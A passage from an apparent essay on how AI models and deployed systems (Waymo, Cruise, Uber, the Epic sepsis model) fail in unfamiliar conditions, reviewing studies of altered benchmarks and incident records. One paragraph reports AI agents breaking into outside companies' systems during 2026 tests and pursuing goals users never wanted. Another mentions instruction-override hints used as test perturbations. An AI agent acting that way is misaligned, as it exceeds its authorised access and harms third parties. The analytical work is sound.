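When asked for the next number after a given one in base 9, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, so it had not simply misread the instructions.

Without examples, GPT-4 did better at sums in base 16 than in base 11, even though base 16 requires six digits that base 10 lacks and base 11 requires only one. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so both are presumably common in training text. How often a base appears in text seems to have mattered more than how closely it resembles base 10. Sums in other bases may still be harder in themselves, and Wu and colleagues accept that base 11 requires an extra digit.

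Other changes had similar effects. GPT-4 could tell whether a short chess opening was legal 87.8% of the time, but only 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

Swapping north and south even helped Google's PaLM-2 work out the positions of objects, raising its accuracy from 84% to 95%. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because some programming libraries draw the vertical axis upside down. Someone designing a test could easily have assumed that the swapped version was the unfamiliar one.

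Models that did well on the ordinary tasks also tended to do well on the altered ones, much as Miller and colleagues found with image classifiers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on transferable skill and partly on recitation.

### Five smaller kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. For a harder test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

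In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
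| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the maths problems in the training data contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, using every number in the question was a shortcut that worked throughout training. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause did not reliably help. The researchers also hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data.

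Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute part of the evidence for this. They repeated the test with 20 of the original 25 models and found that changing the names and numbers made a statistically significant difference for only eight. They also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the significance for four of the eight. One small model, phi-2, did worse on the altered questions when it had to do the sums itself but not when it could write a program to do them, which suggests a weakness in arithmetic rather than reasoning.

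In the original results, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the altered questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks because every model answered the same questions, so larger numbers in the altered versions could have lowered all the scores at once.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant if each answer is partly a matter of chance, as earlier critics assumed. But they argue that anyone who truly understands a question should get every version of it right, so variation between versions is a sign of weakness.

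Długosz and colleagues did not test the irrelevant clauses, which caused much larger drops. Their re-analysis also left out OpenAI's models and all models released after the original study.

### Results from newer models

In the kiwi table, accuracy fell less for the stronger models. Changing names and numbers barely lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, and adding the irrelevant clause lowered o1-preview's by 19 percentage points, compared with 67 for Phi-3-mini. These models differ in more than size, since OpenAI also trained o1-preview to work through problems at length before answering.

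Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, turned the same 100 questions into 4,473 tests by altering them in several ways at increasing strength. She defined a model's collapse point as the mildest level of alteration at which its accuracy fell below 80% of normal. The stronger of the four models she tested, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, were robust to rewording, misspellings and changes of layout. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also robust to irrelevant sentences and padding, which made GPT-4o-mini collapse.

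The performance of all four models collapsed when the question came with contradictory instructions, such as a hint to use the wrong operation or a command to ignore the problem. This result is harder to interpret, because a model that obeys such a command may be following the user's latest instruction, and it is debatable which instruction it should follow.

Some newer models are still sensitive to spelling errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four collections. On school maths, its accuracy fell from 97% to 93% with one kind of typing error and to 82% with another. Across the four collections, keyboard errors lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.7 points when it reasoned at length, compared with about 9 points in its standard mode. With only 100 questions per collection, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

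As models have improved, they have failed less on altered tasks, at least when the changes are to wording, names or numbers. Better generalisation may explain only part of this. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and questions in 2024, so later models may have trained on them, in which case the alterations were already familiar to them.

### Larger versions of the same puzzle

Researchers can also alter a task by making it bigger. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave language models puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, for example by adding disks or blocks. They compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, which write out their working at length before they answer, with similar models that do not, such as DeepSeek's V3.

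The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. The accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues took this to mean that reasoning models can handle larger puzzles before they fail, but have the same basic limitation as ordinary models.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) rejects that conclusion. (Its human author thanks the language model Claude Opus for doing most of the writing.) According to the reply, the models showed some awareness of the limits on how much text they could handle, and the automatic scoring could not distinguish a model that was unable to solve a puzzle from one that stopped writing. It also argues that the scoring could miss that a puzzle had no solution and so count every answer to it as a failure.

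The length of a solution adds to a puzzle's difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of disks, but the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15.

Suppose a model uses the correct method, gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of its other moves, and never corrects its mistakes. It would finish the 10-disk puzzle about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36) and the 15-disk puzzle almost never. A score of zero on large puzzles could therefore result from a small, constant error rate rather than a breakdown in the model's reasoning at a certain size.

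The reply recommends accepting other forms of solution, which could include a program that prints the moves. This would separate knowing the method from carrying it out. Knowing the method may be enough for a system that only gives advice, but a robot has to carry out every step, and an error on move 700 matters even if the method was right.

### Models trained on two operations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They generated all the training data themselves so that they would know what it contained.

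The models trained on short strings of letters and two basic operations. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write both the intermediate and final results.

The models gave fully correct answers 100% of the time on combinations of operations they had practised. They did so only 0.01% of the time when both operations were familiar but the combination was new, and never when one of the operations was new.

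Some models also got the steps right and the answer wrong, or the other way round. Models that had never practised moving the first letter twice in a row wrote correct intermediate steps every time, but almost always gave the wrong answer. Other models practised the two operations in one order and were tested on the opposite order. Their steps were always wrong, but their answers were always right because the order doesn't affect the final string. A person who checked only the steps, or only the answers, would have misjudged these models.

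Zhao and colleagues also varied the length and format of the problems. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to make four. Stray symbols in the question also lowered accuracy, especially when they fell among the letters or the names of the operations.

As with the coins in CoinRun, a little variety in training helped a great deal. The models quickly learned to solve the new kind of problem once it made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training.

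The paper also gives a theoretical explanation, a looser version of the total variation bound with an extra term for the limited number of training examples. This bound allows for a larger loss as conditions become more different but does not predict one, so the evidence that these models are brittle comes from the experiments.

Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found similar behaviour at every size. They saw the same trends when they further trained two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. All of these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

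Size may matter less than the variety of the training data. A model trained on only a few combinations of two operations has little need to learn how to combine operations in general. Commercial models are trained on a vast number of procedures, combined in many ways, and may have learned something more general from them. The experiment shows that chain-of-thought reasoning can fail completely just outside the training distribution, but it cannot show where that boundary lies for a model trained on much of the web. Zhao and colleagues list the secrecy of commercial training data among their study's limitations.

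### Games without instructions

Researchers can write a new task and keep it private instead of altering an old one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, took this approach with ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes plans for hundreds of new interactive environments.

Each environment is a small turn-based game. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent gets no instructions and is not told the objective, so it has to experiment to work out the rules and decide what to aim for. An early preview had six games, three of them private. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each game had 8 to 10 levels and that every new level introduced new mechanics, so an agent could not simply repeat what had worked before. Agents were ranked by the number of levels they completed, with ties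 broken by the number of actions they took.

People can solve all the environments in the full test. When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

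The same model also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model, records earlier turns and carries out the actions the model chooses. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing context, the text and images a model can access when it chooses an action.

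These games have no instructions, so everything an agent knows about the rules comes from its own earlier moves. In the preview, a single game could run to 96,000 actions, far too many for a model to reread in full before each move. If the harness drops the wrong part of the record, the model loses rules it had already worked out. Much of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from difficulty keeping track of a long game rather than difficulty understanding an unfamiliar one, although the two totals are not enough to establish this.

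Under the definitions in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), changing the description of an ARC-AGI-3 game or leaving out the images produces a different environment, even though the underlying task is the same. By those definitions, the foundation is right to use the standard harness to compare models. But companies sell models together with the software around them, so the higher score may be closer to what a customer would get.

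Either score is a huge improvement in six months and strong evidence against the view that language models can only handle tasks they have practised. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations in general, because the new private games used a familiar format. Developers had public examples to practise on and could have generated many similar games. In the robot experiments, training on published alterations gave OpenVLA-OFT+ no clear advantage on new ones, so learning to handle one kind of novelty does not necessarily help with another.

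### Wrong answers and dangerous ones

Puzzles make it easy to discover that a model's skill depends on something its developers had not noticed, such as every number in a question being useful. They also have definite answers, which real emergencies often lack. But a wrong answer to a puzzle does no harm, and the usual score counts all wrong answers equally. A model's score could rise from 80% to 99% while its remaining mistakes became more serious.

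Most of these tests also check whether a system loses skill, not whether it skilfully pursues the wrong outcome, as AI agents did when they broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. An agent could score highly on ARC-AGI-3 and still do this. The test rewards agents for working out an unstated goal, and its designers have made sure that each game has a suitable one. Elsewhere, an agent might settle on a goal that its users never wanted and pursue it very effectively. Safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, can also be less effective on inputs unlike those it covered.

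Some of Golsefid's tests are more like the burning staircase, because the right response is to stop. She rewrote the maths problems so that they had no valid answer, and another language model judged whether each reply recognised this. The four models reliably objected when a question left out essential information or cited made-up evidence. But when the premise was impossible, such as 15 sheep leaving a flock of 10, they tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

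## Failures of deployed systems in unusual conditions

Golsefid could find out how a model handles an impossible premise only because she thought to write one. A system in public use meets difficulties whether or not anyone has thought of them. Power cuts, floods and roadworks, sometimes together, test the whole operation, including the remote staff who help the system when it gets stuck.

However, incidents are harder to interpret than experiments. An experimenter counts every attempt and can calculate a success rate. When Waymo reports that its robotaxis entered closed lanes 13 times, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closed lanes the cars avoided.

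The company responsible for a failure also writes much of the record of it. An American vehicle maker that finds a safety defect files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which publishes it. Waymo's reports are a few pages long and give dates, counts and a short description of the defect, but not the sensor recordings that would let an outsider check the explanation.

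The remedy for a failure depends on whether the condition was new to the system or already known to it or its makers. Better detection of novelty might help in a new situation, but it would not help when a car has already detected the danger and keeps driving.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had access to the car's data and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

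The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software labelled her first as a vehicle, then switched between several labels, including bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

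The software never labelled her as a pedestrian because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently and the operator would have time to take over. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash. It sounded an alert and began to slow down 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian.

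The operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

People cross roads between crosswalks in every city, so the designers had left out a common situation. Better sensors would not have fixed that. A system that flagged unfamiliar objects might have helped, since the changing labels were a sign that something did not fit, but Uber's software started over with each new label.

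Uber later changed the software to allow for such pedestrians, keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and brake without the delay. In the company's simulation of the accident, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. That is good evidence that Uber had fixed the faults behind this accident, but weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual situations. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020, so the revised software never had a long public record.

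### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

In a recall report covering 950 vehicles the following month, Cruise said its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was meant to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, which is sensible if another vehicle has scraped its door, but it should have stayed where it was because a person was underneath it.

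This situation was far more unusual than the one in Tempe, and Cruise could hardly have included a pedestrian being thrown under its car by another vehicle among its training cases. But the car only needed to remain stopped after a collision unless it could establish that moving was safe. It did not need to determine how the woman had got there. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay stopped in such cases. Pulling over was itself a fallback, and it caused harm because the system started it based on an incorrect assessment of what had happened.

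The case also shows how incomplete a company's first account can be. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly on the grounds that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it first met with officials. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that connection problems had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging.

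Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, so no one learned how well the new rule worked in traffic.

### Waymo in a blackout

Most later incidents on the public record involve Waymo, because it runs by far the largest driverless fleet in the United States. A company with fewer cars tends to have fewer incidents, so a shorter list doesn't necessarily mean better software.

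On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it has chosen the safest course. During the blackout these requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited, which added to the congestion.

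These cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, but not so many at once. If 100 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer, two people can handle them all. If every car starts sending ten an hour, the company needs 17 people. Testing one car at a dark junction, however thoroughly, would not reveal this problem, because it depends on how many cars need help at the same time.

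Waymo acknowledged it had set up the confirmations early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It paused the service, had the cars park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began sending cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This means relying more on each car's own decisions, which seems reasonable after 7,000 crossings but also removes a check on those decisions.

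Waymo published this account within days of the blackout, so it describes the changes but not their results. Waymo also did not say how many cars had waited, or for how long.

### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to get through and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

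So the car recognised the hazard but only took precautions when it should have stopped and called for help. Some language models in *EmbodiSafety* also recognised hazards and responded badly.

Waymo did not explain in its filing why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. The reason may be that stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, and most standing water is shallow. Slowing down could then be better on average but disastrous in the rare case where the water is deep. The recall somewhat supports this explanation, because it concerns only higher-speed roads.

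The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places where they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. These restrictions did not change how the cars responded to deep water. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and would have to submit an amended report.

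Waymo's April restrictions depended on forecasting where flooding would occur, and they seem to have been insufficient. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some of those streets may have had lower speed limits, in which case the restrictions would not have applied.

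### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in November 2025 (Parks, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). By then the company had known for at least a year and a half that road closures could confuse its cars. In April 2024, six of them got stuck on a closed freeway on-ramp (San Francisco Standard, *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024). One car had pulled over in an area blocked off by cones, and the others followed it, along with several human drivers. The first car's only other route was the freeway, where Waymo then required a human driver.

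Two years later, the cars could drive on freeways, and closures became more dangerous. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed 13 events. On 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs that a ramp was closed and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

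The Phoenix and Bay Area failures probably had different causes. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, Waymo's filing cites software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. A car with the first fault might detect the cones correctly and still drive between them, because its software ranked a hazard in its own lane as more serious. Waymo does not specify in the filing how many of the seven did this.

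In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a ride in May in which the car drove past construction signs, flashing lights and police, and sped up. The police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. This is a frightened passenger's account rather than data from the car, but it fits the filing's description of cars driving "at speed" in construction zones.

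After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help the cars respond to closures. The Bay Area events followed within a month, and Waymo stopped freeway driving until it could find the causes. It recalled 3,871 vehicles and, from 16 June, installed software that better recognised freeway construction zones, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. It also began identifying planned closures beforehand and gave remote staff more ways to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the last vehicles received the software on 29 June.

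This repair was more thorough than the one for floods, since it covered recognition, priorities and what to do in uncertain situations. The closures in Phoenix had been planned, so the company could have sent its cars the details of those closures, at least, before they set off.

### The same failure in November

In the autumn, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the November recall filing, which lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing, as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The filing lists three more incidents on 9 November, when three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones.

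| Dates in 2026 | Events | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | 7 in the Bay Area | Stopped freeway driving, then installed new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Changed the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after California's order |

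The California DMV was already concerned about two incidents earlier that month. A department spokesman, quoted in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, said that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles. The patrol was carrying out a traffic break, in which officers slow down all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that in the video, an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

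On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, though the company could still test there with trained staff behind the wheel. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. In a statement quoted in WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), it said the construction zone incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

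On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company's only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

The June repair did not solve the problem, but it may have helped. Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. In between, the number of vehicles under recall rose from 3,871 to 4,488, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company expanded its California service area in August. If the cars passed many more construction zones in the autumn than in the spring, they may have entered a smaller share of those zones. Waymo has the data to calculate that share, but the published counts are not enough to do so.

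Waymo blamed the closed-lane incidents on unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, while the DMV called them recurring. Both descriptions can be accurate. Cones, signs, lorries and temporary lanes are arranged differently at each site, and a particular arrangement may never have appeared in Waymo's data. But any car that drives on freeways will eventually encounter construction. A fix for one site might not work at the next, just as training on one set of alterations gave a robot arm no clear advantage on another set.

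### Starting the right response and then abandoning it

The other November recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May. The only detailed description is in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies that paraphrases the filing. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled, but passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

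This car recognised an unusual situation and handled it correctly at first, but its software apparently did not retain the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. A human driver would assume the officer was still there. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, the same day one of its cars tried to get past the highway patrol. The recall concerned officers at junctions, so the update may not have covered patrol cars holding back traffic on a freeway, although a human driver would see that both situations call for obeying the police.

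Waymo's cars made a similar error with school buses. American drivers generally have to stop while a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that some cars had stopped or begun to stop for a bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the company said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times. NHTSA opened the inquiry, which covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, in November 2026 to find out whether the update had failed.

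School buses are common in American suburbs, and their lights and stop arms are largely standardised, so they are much easier to prepare for than construction zones. If the update did fail, it would be hard to attribute the failure to unfamiliar conditions.

### How the cars can be safer on average

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. The company calculated this figure itself by comparing crashes in its driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers. In June, Waymo's safety page listed a 92% reduction, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

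Some independent evidence supports the general claim, though not the exact figure. Besides the American insurers' study of injury crashes, an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company put more cars on the road. Someone who followed only the local news could easily have concluded that the cars were getting worse.

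Waymo can have a good average safety record and still repeat the same failure, because the incidents are rare and none of the closed-lane incidents hurt anyone. In mid-2026, Waymo was adding 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, its fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Based on the crash rates that Waymo reports, human drivers would have had about 83 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo about 15.

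The 11 closed-lane incidents involved no collisions, so they don't appear in the comparison of injuries or of serious injuries. If all 11 had injured someone, Waymo's total would have risen to about 26, still 69% below the human figure. They would have affected the comparison of serious injuries more, because those are much rarer.

A crash rate is therefore a poor measure of a hazard that has not yet led to a crash. Construction workers in a closed lane rely on drivers staying out of it, and 11 incursions without an injury do not show that later ones will be harmless. Under the rule of three, they are compatible with a true injury rate of up to about one in four incursions.

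Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that the incidents are independent. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one car misreads an arrangement of cones, the next probably will too. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day, and five of the six Phoenix events also happened on one day. Other drivers mostly don't repeat a human driver's misjudgement, although people can also copy mistakes, as drivers did when they followed a Waymo onto the closed ramp in 2024.

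Human drivers also enter construction zones, sometimes with fatal results. The DMV's order shows that Waymo's cars had a recurring fault. It does not show that they were worse than people at avoiding closed lanes, which would require comparable rates for both. The regulator did not need that comparison to act, because a company can be expected to repair a fault it has already recalled its vehicles to fix.

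### An alarm for sepsis

Hospitals keep a record of every patient, so researchers can calculate how often a system fails there, which they can't do from road incidents alone. Such records let researchers check a widely used model from Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals. The model scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed it with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

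*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

At the study's alert threshold, the model would have raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only about one alarm in eight was correct. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group an early warning could have helped most.

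Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a hypothetical threshold and had not adjusted the model as a hospital would before using it. Adjusting the threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms but not the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

Part of the problem may have been that the model had partly learned to detect when doctors already suspected sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood tests and antibiotics, and those orders appear in the patient's record. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the model at the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was close to 0.5, the level of guessing, when they used only scores from before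 doctors had ordered a blood culture.

This resembles the way a chest tube, inserted as treatment, gives away a collapsed lung on an X-ray. The score looks accurate in past records largely because it reflects what happened after treatment began. It is least useful before treatment, when a doctor most needs it. This failure can occur even within the same hospital.

Epic revised the model in 2022. According to Ross's STAT News report, *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it.

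Local training should reduce problems caused by differences between hospitals, but it offers less protection when the patients at a single hospital change. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 filled wards with people whose fevers and breathing problems resembled sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35% (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2021). Epic had developed the model before COVID-19 existed, and the model had no way to indicate that it was scoring patients with a new disease. Staff at Michigan turned the alerts off in April 2020.

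## Trials of training methods meant to prepare systems for the unfamiliar

Staff at Michigan could switch off the sepsis alerts because doctors could treat patients without them, but a robot halfway up a staircase has nobody to take over. Researchers have therefore tried to train systems to keep acting correctly in conditions their training examples don't cover. Most methods either make the examples more varied or change what the system learns from the variety already there.

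### Randomising the simulator

A policy trained in simulation can come to depend on the simulator's errors, such as a floor with slightly too much grip or motors that are slightly too strong. Domain randomisation is meant to prevent this. Engineers choose a range for each of several properties of the simulated world, such as friction and the robot's mass. They then train a single policy on many copies of the simulator at once, each with values picked at random from those ranges. If the ranges are wide enough, the policy should handle the real world as one more variation.

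*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a project on four-legged robots, ran 4,096 simulated copies of a robot at once on one graphics card. The friction under the feet ranged from 0.4 to 1.1, the centre of mass shifted slightly, and the ground became higher and rougher as training went on. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) describes similar training for a robot called ANYmal. The researchers varied the weight of its body and legs, pushed it, occasionally made its feet slip, and built four types of stairs.

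The method has worked well for walking. According to the review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), Tan and colleagues were among the first to use it on legged robots, in 2018. Early policies were often blind to their surroundings. Later teams also randomised the simulated cameras, and their robots could walk reliably by sight on very uneven ground. *Barkour* (2023), an agility benchmark for robot dogs, tested faster movements. Simulated and real performance differed notably on jumps and slopes, where the robot could exceed 2 metres per second. The researchers found that randomising how strongly the torso resists turning and modelling the motors more accurately were critical for closing this gap.

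As in that case, engineers often add a variation after they have seen a robot struggle. *HuMBLE* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, randomised joint friction because one robot's ankles tended to stick, and added rough ground to deal with another problem. *BarlowWalk* (2025) reports effective adaptation to the terrain found around people, after training on rough ground, obstacles, and slopes and stairs both up and down. These variations are sensible for an intact building but may not prepare a robot for a damaged one.

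Randomly varying a simulator cannot remove an error that every version shares. The ANYmal researchers found that simulated stairs built from a height map had slightly sloping faces where real steps are vertical. The policy exploited the slopes in simulation and then did badly on real stairs, so the researchers built the simulated steps from boxes instead.

Every copy of the simulation also lacks fire, because no setting of friction, mass or roughness produces a flame. To train the robot to avoid fire, engineers would have to simulate it, give the robot a heat sensor, and deduct points when the robot walks into the fire.

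Randomisation might still help with a fire's side effects. A robot that has practised on slippery ground should cope better with steps wet from the sprinklers, although the same skill could also let it get closer to the flames.

### Looking for what stays constant

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and worst-group training use examples sorted by environment, such as the building or hospital they came from. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, pools all the examples and minimises the average error.

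Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats the network as two parts, one that turns the input into features and a simple classifier that turns those features into an answer. The aim of training is to find features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. In practice, training minimises the usual error plus a penalty that grows when a different classifier would work better in one of the environments.

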